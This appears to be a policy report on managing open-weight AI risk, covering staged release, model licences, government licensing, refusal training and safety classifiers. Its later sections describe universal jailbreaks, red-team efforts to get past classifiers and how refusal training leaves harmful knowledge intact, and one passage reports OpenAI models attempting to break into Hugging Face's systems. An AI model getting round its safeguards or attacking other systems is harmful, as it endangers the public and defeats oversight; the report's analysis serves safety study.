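Moonshot in effect gave K3 a short staged release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* recommends offering partial access first, so that a developer can look for unexpected uses and change its plans before publishing the weights. Staging does not oblige the developer to change them. The two institutes published their results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published them under a custom licence.

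### Using the delay

If nobody steals the weights, restricting the best hacking models gives defenders about four to seven months, and only those with early access can make full use of that time.

Anthropic has extended Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for selected defenders, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Companies can also scan their own code with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. A new fund provides $35 million in credits for work such as finding and patching flaws in open-source software. The fund may be especially valuable because companies everywhere build on open-source code that a few volunteers maintain.

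The four months start when the restricted model appears, not when a defender gets access to it, so a two-week review uses up more than a tenth of the time. After a defender finds a flaw, someone must write and test a patch, and then every user has to install it. Attackers can compare the patched program with the old one to locate the flaw, which increases the risk to anyone who is slow to update. Hospitals and factories often run equipment for years without updates, and a delay of a few months will not change that.

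Organisations can prepare without knowing the flaws, for example by keeping backups offline and dividing a network so that an intruder cannot reach all of it. AISI notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has already advised organisations to invest in basic security and use AI in their defences. Comparable measures in biology include having every company that makes custom DNA screen its customers' orders. That is worth doing, but it requires agreement among companies and governments in many countries, which is likely to take years.

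### The case for open weights

The case for restricting access to a model's weights has to be weighed against the losses, and one of the clearest is research. The release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the leading ones, and AISI uses open weights for some of its safety work. Shevlane replies that a host could let academics run tests on the inside of a private model without giving them a copy. This would help, but the host would decide which tests to allow, and it has little reason to assist its critics.

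Open weights also make users less dependent on a provider, which cannot alter or withdraw a model they have already downloaded. Customers who lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the June 2026 suspension had no such protection, and DIGIT reports that a group of American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first. Open models can also help defenders. The Decoder reports that in July Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, used them to fend off an attempt by OpenAI models to break into its systems. Vetted access may give defenders a stronger model, but a two-day application is too slow during an attack.

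Poorer countries have the most to gain from open-weight models, because a country without the chips or money to train a model can still download a small one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2024 study that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, of which 30 offered the processors that AI needs. The United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity in large clusters, and China has about 15 per cent.

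This is a strong argument for publishing small models but a weaker one for publishing the largest. It takes eighteen H100s just to hold the compressed weights of Kimi K3, and few of the institutions in question have that many. Governments could discourage the release of the few most dangerous models and still preserve most of the benefit. But small models keep improving. The price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024, so a limit based on ability would gradually come to apply to models that run on an ordinary server.

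Opponents of restriction also worry that vetting gives developers the power to decide who gets the best tools for defending themselves. The US government also takes part in these decisions for Anthropic's highest tier, so a Brazilian grid operator that wants this kind of testing depends on an American company and American officials. Shevlane anticipated this objection and replied that developers could hand these decisions to an outside body, or governments could regulate them. Neither has happened on an international scale. Open weights only partly solve the problem, because a small number of companies also train the good open models and could stop publishing them.

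The main reply to all these arguments is that a developer who waits can still publish the weights later. When a model brings a large new ability to do harm, users lose relatively little by waiting a few months. This reply fails when a comparable model is already available for download.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests pairing any restriction with subsidised access to monitored cloud services, so that fewer people turn to unmonitored alternatives. A university in Nairobi could then afford to use a leading model without holding its weights, and the host could still close the account of anyone who misused it. However, the subsidy would not end the university's dependence on a foreign provider.

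## Use licences and government licences

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer choose who uses them, but it can attach a use licence that lists forbidden uses. Tens of thousands of models carry such licences. Government licences for training or releasing a model are still mostly a proposal.

### How a behavioural-use clause works

An ordinary software licence lets people copy, alter and pass on a program, which under copyright law only the owner could otherwise do. A behavioural-use clause in the licence for an AI model makes this permission depend on how people use the model. For example, the licence for BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience research project, forbids using it to defame or harass others. Someone who does so breaks the contract and, in theory, also loses the right to copy the model.

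Downloaded models are usually passed on to other people, so BLOOM's licence, one of the Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), requires anyone who publishes a modified version to include the same restrictions in its terms. Suppose a hobbyist publishes a fine-tuned version of BLOOM, and a marketing company that has never dealt with BigScience downloads it. If the hobbyist left out the restrictions, the company may never learn that they exist.

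OpenRAIL licences are RAIL licences that otherwise allow free reuse, including commercial reuse. The table compares them with the other common kinds.

| Terms | Where the forbidden uses appear | Duties of someone who passes on a modified model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRAIL | In the licence | Impose the same restrictions on the next user |
| Meta's Llama licences | In an acceptable use policy that forms part of the licence | Include the licence and, under Llama 3.1, start the new model's name with "Llama" |
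| Google's Gemma terms | In a separate prohibited use policy | Impose the same restrictions on the next user |
| MIT and Apache 2.0 | Nowhere | Keep the copyright notices and, under Apache, mark any changes |

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences come from open-source software and allow any use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer can't simply add a list of forbidden uses to them. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without conditions on use, does not require users to accept anything, and gives a complete list of the conditions for passing the work on. Alibaba has nevertheless published a usage policy for its Qwen models, most of which it releases under Apache 2.0. The models' pages do not mention the policy, so a user who reads only the licence would reasonably conclude that anything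 is allowed.

The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, does not approve any that exclude a field of use, so a model whose licence has behavioural-use clauses cannot count as open source. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) finds no consensus on how open-source principles should apply to weights, and developers continue to write their own licences.

### How common the clauses are and what they forbid

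*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest count, covering 1.7 million models on Hugging Face. Of these, 38 per cent, or almost 650,000, had a licence. The paper reports behavioural-use clauses on 12.1 per cent of models and open-source licences on 61.5 per cent. These must be shares of the licensed models, because together they far exceed 38 per cent. On that basis, about 79,000 models had behavioural-use clauses, less than 5 per cent of all those examined.

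An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that the share grew from almost nothing in mid-2022 to over 20 per cent eighteen months later. If the two studies used the same counting method, the share has since fallen, even though the number of models with such clauses has probably risen.

The clauses are more common among popular models. Of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, Chae and colleagues found that 21.2 per cent had a use policy and 61.4 per cent had a permissive licence. But an attacker will usually want a capable model rather than a popular one, and some of the most capable have no such clauses. DeepSeek attached use restrictions to its V3 model and then released R1 under the MIT licence. Moonshot uses a modified MIT licence for Kimi. Reed Smith's *Who's Liable if Your AI Model Generates Infringing Content?* groups that licence with MIT and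 Apache 2.0 as licences that typically disclaim all responsibility.

McDuff and colleagues investigated which uses people want to forbid by studying a website where developers could assemble their own licence from ten compulsory clauses and fifteen optional ones. Developers made 308 licences in fourteen months. The most popular clauses forbade deception, breaking the law and creating malware. The least popular concerned activities that risk death or injury, perhaps because people found it hard to imagine how a text generator could cause a death. A ban on breaking the law would cover chemical weapons anyway, so leaving out these clauses probably matters little.

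The large companies' policies prohibit similar uses, including violence, invasion of privacy, impersonation, disinformation and harm to children. Many also forbid medical, legal or financial advice without a qualified person's review. Henderson and Lemley (2024) report in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that the models gave such advice when asked, so in this case the developers had not tried to make their models comply with the licence terms.

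### An imagined breach

Suppose a company in Paris publishes an image model under a licence that forbids sexual images of real people without their consent. An anonymous operator downloads the model, fine-tunes it to produce such images, and sells them through a website.

The company first has to detect the breach. It cannot see what happens on the operator's computer, but the website is public and one of the victims may complain. It then has to show that the images came from its model. McDuff and colleagues consider the tools for this severely lacking. Software can scan a project's code to identify the model it contains, but cannot detect how people use that model. Hidden marks in the images or in the model's behaviour might eventually help. If the operator had used the images privately for blackmail, or had asked a language model about toxins, the company would probably never have found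 out.

Next, it has to identify the operator. The web host and the payment company may have a name, but they are unlikely to hand it over without a court order, and the name may be false. The operator may also live in a country whose courts will not enforce the licence, a problem Henderson and colleagues raised in 2023.

Even if the operator lives in California, the company still needs a legal ground to sue (a cause of action). It could claim copyright infringement if it has any copyright in the weights, or breach of contract if the operator agreed to a contract. An operator who got the model from somebody else's copy, with no terms attached, may not have accepted any contract.

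Even a company that wins the lawsuit may gain little. Damages normally compensate whoever sues, but here the people in the pictures suffered most of the harm. A court could order the operator to close the website and stop using the model, though other people would still have copies of the fine-tuned version.

If the company had a 50% chance of succeeding at each of these five steps, only one breach in 32 would end in a remedy. Enforcement would most often fail at detection when the misuse is private, and at identification when it is public. The licence therefore works best against businesses that are easy to find and have something to lose, which are also the least likely to break it.

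In a similar case, the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites in August 2024 for using modified open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. The suit relied on California's business law rather than a licence, so the city did not have to prove who owned the weights or whether anyone had accepted the licence terms.

### Who owns the weights

Peter Henderson, lead author of the 2023 review, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, think that many of these terms would fail in an American court. A normal open-source licence is enforceable because the owner has a copyright and can withdraw permission to copy, but Henderson and Lemley argue that developers probably have no copyright in their weights.

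They give two main reasons to doubt that copyright protects model weights. First, US copyright requires a human author, but a training algorithm sets the billions of numbers in a model. The US Copyright Office has compared writing a prompt for an image generator to instructing a commissioned artist, who decides how the picture looks. Choosing the data and the training method gives a developer similarly little control over any particular weight. Second, copyright excludes procedures and methods of operation, and the weights are in effect a procedure for turning an input into an output.

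Copyright protects compiled software, even though it is also a string of numbers that people can't read. Henderson and Lemley argue that this protection doesn't extend to model weights, because a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, whereas no person wrote the weights in any form. Their argument is persuasive, but no American court had settled the question when Chae and colleagues reviewed it in 2026.

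Developers have two other copyright arguments, both weak. They could claim that the weights store the developers' own copyrighted text, but this would help the authors and publishers who are suing AI companies for storing their work. They could also rely on the software that runs the model, which copyright probably protects, but users can easily replace that software.

Contract law offers another way to restrict use, since people can agree on limits for something neither of them owns. Meta asks people to accept its terms before they download Llama from the official site, which is probably enough to form a contract. But a contract binds only those who made it, and many people get their copies from somewhere else.

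In the United States, federal copyright law also overrides state-law contract claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, which is called pre-emption. Courts disagree about when a contract claim meets that test. In 1996 the appeals court in Chicago held that a claim under a simple contract almost never does, because the contract affects only its two parties. In 2022 the appeals court in New York rejected a claim by Genius, a song lyrics website, that Google had broken its terms of use by copying lyrics, which Genius did not own. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed claims by X, formerly Twitter, against a company that had collected X users' public posts, ruling that X was trying to create a private copyright system.

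Henderson and Lemley expect courts following these precedents to be least likely to uphold clauses against building a competing model, because those clauses restrict copying most directly. Clauses against malware or impersonation have a better chance because they protect the public from harms that have little to do with copying. Courts are therefore most likely to uphold the clauses most relevant to dangerous misuse, at least against someone who agreed to them.

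Hacking law is unlikely to prohibit removing the refusals from a downloaded model. In 2021 the US Supreme Court held that someone with lawful access to a computer system does not commit hacking merely by using it for a forbidden purpose, and a person who has downloaded a model already has lawful access to every part of it.

The law in Europe may be different. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* also doubts that copyright covers weights, but considers the EU's separate database right a strong candidate. But the EU's highest court has held that this right protects investment in collecting existing data, not in creating new data. Training creates the weights, so a developer would have to persuade a court that training instead extracts them from something that already existed.

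Better drafting could solve some of the problems. Chae and colleagues propose a version of Apache 2.0 that refers to models and outputs instead of source code, covers legal rights besides copyright, and attaches the list of forbidden uses. The Linux Foundation released OpenMDW 1.1, a licence framework for models, in May 2026, according to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*. Clearer terms would remove contradictions like the one in Qwen's terms, but they can't create a property right that the law does not recognise, or bind someone who never accepted them.

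*Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026) describes how AI vendors already use contracts to control value that public law deliberately leaves unowned. This suggests that contracts can matter a great deal even where no one holds a property right, but mainly between businesses that deal with each other directly.

### The record of enforcement

By late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over a responsible-use clause, even though people had openly used image models for purposes the licences forbid. In 2025, McDuff and colleagues still described such clauses as untested in court.

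The costs of a lawsuit don't fully explain this, because some of these developers are among the richest companies in the world. They may also be afraid of winning, because AI companies collect much of their training data from websites whose terms forbid it, and a judgment that strengthened terms of use could be expensive for them. Losing would be awkward too, because it would show everyone else that their own terms have no force.

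Enforcement is limited and happens outside court. After the first Llama model leaked in 2023, Meta sent copyright notices to websites that hosted copies. It gave up as the copies spread and some recipients contested the notices. Providers of hosted models have had more success because they can close an account without a court order. In January 2024 OpenAI banned the developer of a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination.

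### What use licences still achieve

A company with lawyers will usually obey a licence even if it may not be enforceable, because a dispute costs more than choosing another model. Henderson and Lemley also cite evidence that people feel bound by contracts that a court would not enforce. A hospital that reads a licence banning unsupervised medical advice may well have a doctor check the model's answers.

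Licences also give hosting sites a reason to act against misuse. Chae and colleagues suggest that sites could remove or hide repeatedly misused models, and could require users to acknowledge the safety information before downloading. Sites could do both without a court deciding who owns the weights.

A licence clause can also express a norm that a government could not impose. For example, a developer may forbid hate speech in a licence, although the US Constitution prevents Congress from banning most of it. Norms seem to be converging, since McDuff and colleagues found a lot of shared wording in the licences they compared.

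Despite these benefits, use licences have drawbacks for honest users. The licence for Llama 3.2 forbids circumventing the model's safety measures and makes no exception for researchers who want to test them. This may lead careful academics to drop useful studies, even though criminals will ignore the clause. Bans on medical uses may also do more harm than good where people would otherwise get no medical advice.

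Governments can strengthen a licence clause by writing it into law. The California AI Transparency Act requires large providers of generative AI to build hidden labels into the content their systems produce, and to require licensees by contract to keep the labels working. A provider that learns of a breach must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Henderson and Lemley doubt that anyone will enforce the contractual term, but the Act itself requires the licensee to stop using the system once the licence is revoked. That duty does not depend entirely on who owns the weights, though it would still be hard to enforce against an anonymous user.

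### Permission before training or release

In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration mentioned the possibility of an agency approving a model's use licence before the developer publishes the weights. This might produce better licences, but it would not make misuse easier to detect.

Most proposals for government licences would instead require approval of the model or its developer. *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and co-authors, considers licensing at two stages. Under a deployment licence, a developer could release an advanced model widely only after showing a regulator that the model meets safety standards, much as a drug company must test a medicine before selling it. A development licence would be required before a large training run, because a dangerous model could be stolen before anyone has decided whether to release it. This licence could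 depend on how the developer manages risk and protects the model's weights. Anderljung and his co-authors reserved licensing for the highest-risk models and warned that it could be too heavy a burden for the models of 2023.

A government licence avoids most of the weaknesses of a use licence. The regulator deals with a few known companies rather than millions of unknown users, and it acts before harm occurs. It can later withdraw its approval of a hosted model, but it must decide on an open-weight model before release because the weights can't be recalled afterwards.

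A common objection to licensing is that it would protect the companies that already lead the industry. If an application cost $5 million, it would add 1 per cent to the cost of a $500 million model but 50 per cent to the cost of a $10 million one. Exempting smaller models would remove most of this problem, but the largest companies could still influence the standards because they have much of the expertise needed to write them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic offered to contribute tests and tools that the government could apply to other developers, and called for strong regulation that applies equally to all developers. A smaller competitor might reasonably worry about rules written with a larger rival's help. The best protection is a regulator with its own testers and published standards, so that outsiders can see whether a requirement reduces risk or merely raises costs.

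Thresholds also go out of date, because better training methods let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, while California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act uses a threshold of 10²⁶. Training Kimi K3 probably took fewer operations than the Californian threshold, yet the model could complete a simulated attack on a company network. Lowering the threshold would help for a while, but it would also cover more models that are harmless.

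A regulator can measure a model's dangerous abilities directly only after training, which is too late to decide who needs permission to train. A sensible system would probably base development licences on computing power and release licences on measured abilities. The thresholds would need regular revision, which is easier if the legislature lets the regulator change them.

The hardest objection is that an American licence would not bind foreign developers such as Moonshot, and a criminal in Ohio could download Kimi from a server anywhere. The US government could require a licence to sell access to foreign models in the United States, which would influence cloud companies and their customers but do very little about private downloads. As long as American developers lead by some months, a licence could still delay the open release of the most dangerous abilities by about that long. A longer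 delay would need an agreement with China, whose draft export rules would automatically license most open releases.

Henderson and Lemley prefer laws against harmful conduct to restrictions on open models. Such laws already cover fraud, hacking and much else, and they do not restrict honest users. But they are enforced only after the event and deter only people who fear getting caught, which is a serious weakness if a single attack could kill thousands.

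### The executive order of June 2026

The United States has chosen a voluntary system. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after backing out of signing a draft on 21 May, hours before the planned signing. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR mentions reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had raised concerns, and calls the final order a scaled-back version of the draft. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes the two as nearly identical.

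The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

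The developer can decline any of this. The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for developing or releasing a model. "Up to 30 days" sets no minimum, so a developer could offer a single day. The tests cover only hacking, not biological or chemical weapons.

The NSA's use of measured ability avoids the problem of compute thresholds becoming outdated. But because the tests are classified, a developer may not know whether its model is covered until it asks, and outsiders can't judge whether the NSA has set the right threshold.

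Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the order creates a substantial, though voluntary, system for reviewing models before release. If Congress later wanted a mandatory licence, the tests and a working definition would already exist. The order also does not limit agencies' powers under other laws. Ten days after it was signed, the Commerce Department issued an export order on Fable and Mythos that in practice gave the government more control than the voluntary review would have.

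Anthropic has since promised more than the order asks for. It will give the government early access to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. It will also provide staff and computing power to help the government's testers. These commitments are useful, but a company can abandon a voluntary promise when a competitor gets ahead, which is presumably one reason Anthropic wants binding rules for everyone.

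The voluntary review may not cover open-weight models. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) cites reports that the White House's unpublished guidelines exclude them. This would be a strange exception if the review is meant to catch dangerous models, because an open-weight release is irreversible.

The order also adopts Henderson and Lemley's preferred approach. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI for hacking, under existing laws on computer crime, identity fraud and wire fraud. This requires no new offence, but prosecutors must still find the hacker.

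### Binding rules and pending legislation

Binding rules in Europe and US states mostly require developers to disclose information about their models rather than get permission to release them. California's frontier law requires developers of the largest models to disclose safety risks, and New York has also passed laws on frontier models. The EU's AI Act requires developers to document general-purpose models but not to get approval before release.

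The EU exempts open-source models from some of this paperwork, although their developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. It also requires a free and open-source licence, so a developer that adds a long list of forbidden uses may lose the exemption. For smaller models, the law could therefore slightly discourage the behavioural-use clauses that other policymakers recommend.

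In the United States, a bipartisan discussion draft released around the time of the June order would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override certain state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. If Congress passed a version that overrode the frontier AI laws in California and New York without imposing equivalent federal duties, developers would have fewer binding obligations than now.

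## Alignment fine-tuning and safety classifiers

Unlike export controls, access rules and licences, alignment fine-tuning changes the model itself, training it to refuse harmful requests. Safety classifiers catch some of the harmful requests that the model fails to refuse.

### How a model learns to refuse

A base model, which has gone through only the first phase of training, continues whatever text it receives. If someone asks it how to make a nerve agent, it may well produce instructions, because answers tend to follow questions in its training data. Developers don't publish every detail of how they change this, but the standard method has four steps:

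1. People or other models write good answers to thousands of requests, including refusals of harmful ones. The developer fine-tunes the base model to imitate them, which produces the reference model.
2. The reference model gives two answers to the same request, and a judge picks the better one. The judge can be a paid worker or another AI model with a list of written principles.
3. The developer trains a reward model, which gives each answer a score, to agree with these judgements.
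4. In reinforcement learning, the model answers many more requests and the reward model scores the answers. The developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the reference model.

AI judges are cheaper than human ones, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says the company still uses crowd workers to choose between answers.

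The third step makes the following quantity, the preference loss, as small as possible:

L = −E[ log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ) ]

Here x is the request, a is the answer the judge preferred, b is the one the judge rejected, and r(x, a) and r(x, b) are the reward model's scores for them. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between the scores into a probability that the judge prefers a. The logarithm is natural, and E is the average over all judged pairs.

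Suppose that x asks for instructions for making a nerve agent, a is a refusal and b is a set of instructions. An untrained reward model might score both answers 0, which gives a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. After training, it might score the refusal 2 and the instructions −1. The difference of 3 gives a probability of 0.95 and a loss of 0.05. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 3.05, so training strongly discourages that mistake.

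The fourth step keeps the reward model fixed and makes this training objective as large as possible:

J = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]

Now y is an answer from the model in training, π(y|x) is the probability that this model gives answer y to request x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the reference model. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty, and E is the average over requests and the model's answers to them. The penalty is necessary because the reward model only approximates human judgement. Without it, the model could start giving strange, useless answers that score well, or refusing any request that mentions poison.

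Suppose the refusal and the instructions are the only possible answers in this example, the reference model refuses 40 per cent of the time, and β is 0.5. The best possible π multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Before rescaling, this gives 0.6 × e^(−2), or 0.08, for the instructions and 0.4 × e^4, or 21.8, for the refusal. After rescaling, the model gives the instructions about 0.4 per cent of the time instead of 60 per cent.

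At that point the refusal has a net score of 1.54, which is its score of 2 minus a penalty of 0.46. The instructions have the same net score, −1 plus 2.54, because they have become much rarer than in the reference model. The model therefore can't raise its average by making either response more likely. With a stronger penalty (β = 1), it would still give the instructions 7 per cent of the time.

Some developers vary this method by training directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. OpenAI's variant, Deliberative Alignment, teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.

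### Why the ability remains

In this example, the chance of getting the instructions never falls to zero, because the training rescales the reference model's probabilities without reducing any of them to zero. The objective scores only the model's answers. It includes nothing that would remove the chemistry the model learned earlier, and a prompt unlike those in the training can make the unwanted answer likely again.

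Test results support this explanation. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that successful jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. If the training had erased the knowledge, the answers should have been much worse. In 2023, Henderson and colleagues considered refusal training an essential part of a safe release, but noted that hackers were already selling ways round it.

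Trained refusals are still useful because they stop most direct requests and rarely block honest users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports tests of single requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation), Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 96.9 per cent of the harmful requests and refused only 0.01 per cent of the harmless ones. The system prompt from Anthropic's own app halved the failures, raising the share of harmless responses to 98.5 per cent, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests to 0.49 per cent, or about one in 200.

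These averages cover policy areas of very different severity, so they don't show how often the model would help with a weapon. New models also don't always improve on earlier ones. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its other recent models did.

### Classifiers around a hosted model

Developers add classifiers for the most dangerous subjects because a failure rate of one or two per cent, though tolerable for insults, is too high for nerve agents. According to Anthropic, Fable 5's classifiers for hacking work in two stages. A probe first checks all traffic by reading the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Running the more expensive second check on only part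 of the traffic presumably saves money. On most of Anthropic's products, a weaker model then answers the blocked request.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company makes such a classifier. Staff write rules about what to block and what to allow, ask experts to comment, produce training examples that follow the rules, and train the classifier on those examples. They can later rewrite the rules and retrain the classifier without changing the main model, which makes a classifier much easier to correct than a refusal trained into the model.

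Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, so they show how much can depend on classifiers. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5 gained full control of the program for more than half of the 41 Chrome flaws in ExploitBench. When Anthropic applied Fable 5's safeguards to the same test, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns, so the model had sometimes done a fair amount of work by then. The attempts were also undisguised, so the test measured coverage, not resistance to jailbreaks.

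The classifiers for hacking sort requests into four categories, which Anthropic published in full:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, authorised attacks to test a system | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large share |
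| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic knows that many of the requests it blocks in the third category are harmless. It blocks them because harmful and harmless requests can look alike, so a classifier that allowed every request that seemed harmless would also allow some dangerous ones. In biology, for example, makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Anthropic adds that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous work as ordinary research.

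Developers therefore set the classifier to block requests that are probably harmless but resemble harmful ones, which Anthropic calls the safety margin. The margin also limits the damage from a minor jailbreak, because a user whose disguised request gets only slightly past the classifier obtains material within the margin, which is unlikely to be dangerous.

A wider margin reduces misses but causes more false alarms. The figures below are illustrative and assume a million requests, of which 200 are harmful.

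| Margin | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Extra false alarms for each extra harmful request blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 160 | 40 | 1,000 | – |
| Medium | 190 | 10 | 10,000 | 300 |
| Wide | 198 | 2 | 50,000 | 5,000 |

Widening the margin from narrow to medium stops 30 more harmful requests, with 300 additional false alarms for each one stopped. Widening it from medium to wide stops only eight more, with 5,000 additional false alarms for each. Whether the second step is worthwhile depends on how much harm one missed request could do.

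A better classifier can reduce false alarms without missing more harmful requests. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then retrained the classifier and announced in August 2026 that about 85 per cent fewer biology questions were going to the weaker model. If false alarms under the wide margin in the table fell by the same proportion, they would drop from 50,000 to 7,500. Anthropic said the new classifier still generally caught dangerous requests but did not say how many it missed, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a narrower margin.

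### Measured resistance to jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unlocks one kind of answer, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, so an attacker can use it for every stage of a plan. By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

The effort required had nevertheless grown. The institute's experts took ten minutes to get one leading model to answer questions about biological misuse with an already public method, but needed a new method and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer.

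Resistance to jailbreaking also depends on the subject and the developer. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful subjects. Among recent models from different developers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies calls time a fairly rough measure, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

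More capable models are not necessarily better at resisting jailbreaks. In a public competition, models' scores on a difficult science test accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in their resistance. The UK AI Security Institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them. Developers can therefore improve protection by working harder on it, but a company can also release a highly capable model with very weak safeguards.

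An American government test found an even larger gap between developers. According to TechRepublic, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combined harmful requests with publicly known jailbreaks in 2025. DeepSeek's models complied in 95 to 100 per cent of cases, and American models in 5 to 12 per cent. The American models included gpt-oss, an open-weight model, so publishing a model's weights does not by itself make it easy to jailbreak with well-known methods. This conclusion does not extend to attacks that alter the weights.

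The main results of 2026 concern Anthropic's safeguards against hacking. The table sets them beside the British institute's two earlier tests.

| Model and subject | Testers' effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model, biology | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak |
| A model released six months later, biology | More than 7 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| Fable 5, hacking | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
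| Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's, hacking | About 1,000 hours, by many people competing for rewards | Two narrow jailbreaks, no universal one |
| Fable 5.1, hacking | 74 hours, by a contractor | No universal jailbreak, and no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |

The times cannot be used as a ranking. The British institute also ran the Fable 5 test, and warned that its results were interim and that the time taken was not comparable with its other tests. Anthropic estimated the 1,000 hours from about 100,000 attempts. The participants could not automate their attacks through an API, and 1,000 hours spread over many people probably achieves less than the same time from one team building on its own progress.

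Fable 5's safeguards seem to stop people who copy a jailbreak from the internet, but not a skilled team with time to develop its own. When one of Anthropic's outside partners tried 30 public jailbreaks, the model complied with none of the partner's single harmful requests about hacking. The British experts, however, got answers to such questions within hours. Anthropic expects the classifiers to withstand top experts for several days, not indefinitely, and plans to update them when someone finds a universal jailbreak.

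Anthropic's own automated attacker is useful for comparing models under the same conditions. It completed 73 per cent of a set of hacking tasks with Opus 4.7, 57 per cent with Opus 4.8 and 5 per cent with Fable 5. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that an outside company's automated attacker got useful information from only two of 200 questions, both dual-use. The contractor who spent 74 hours ended four sessions with a working exploit, but a less capable model had supplied the critical steps. These are good results, though Anthropic chose most of the testers and published the findings itself.

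### A scale for severity

People often disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch in June 2026, and that Anthropic denied the claim. Days later, a report of another bypass led to the export order that took the model offline. Anthropic then began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so that companies and governments could agree on which ones need urgent action.

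The draft covers only hacking. It scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The answers significantly speed up the work of experts |
| Breadth | The method works for a single flaw | The method works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | The method works on the first or second try |
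| Discoverability | Finding the method takes months of specialist work | The method is already public |

The sum of the scores determines the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is automatically rated CJS-0, however easy it is to use. Reviewers can raise the level, for example if a fix will take a long time, but they can't lower it.

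Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell at that time, before any other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The scale applies the idea of marginal risk to jailbreaks and has a similar weakness. As freely available models get better at hacking, the same behaviour will score lower, even though the total danger may have increased.

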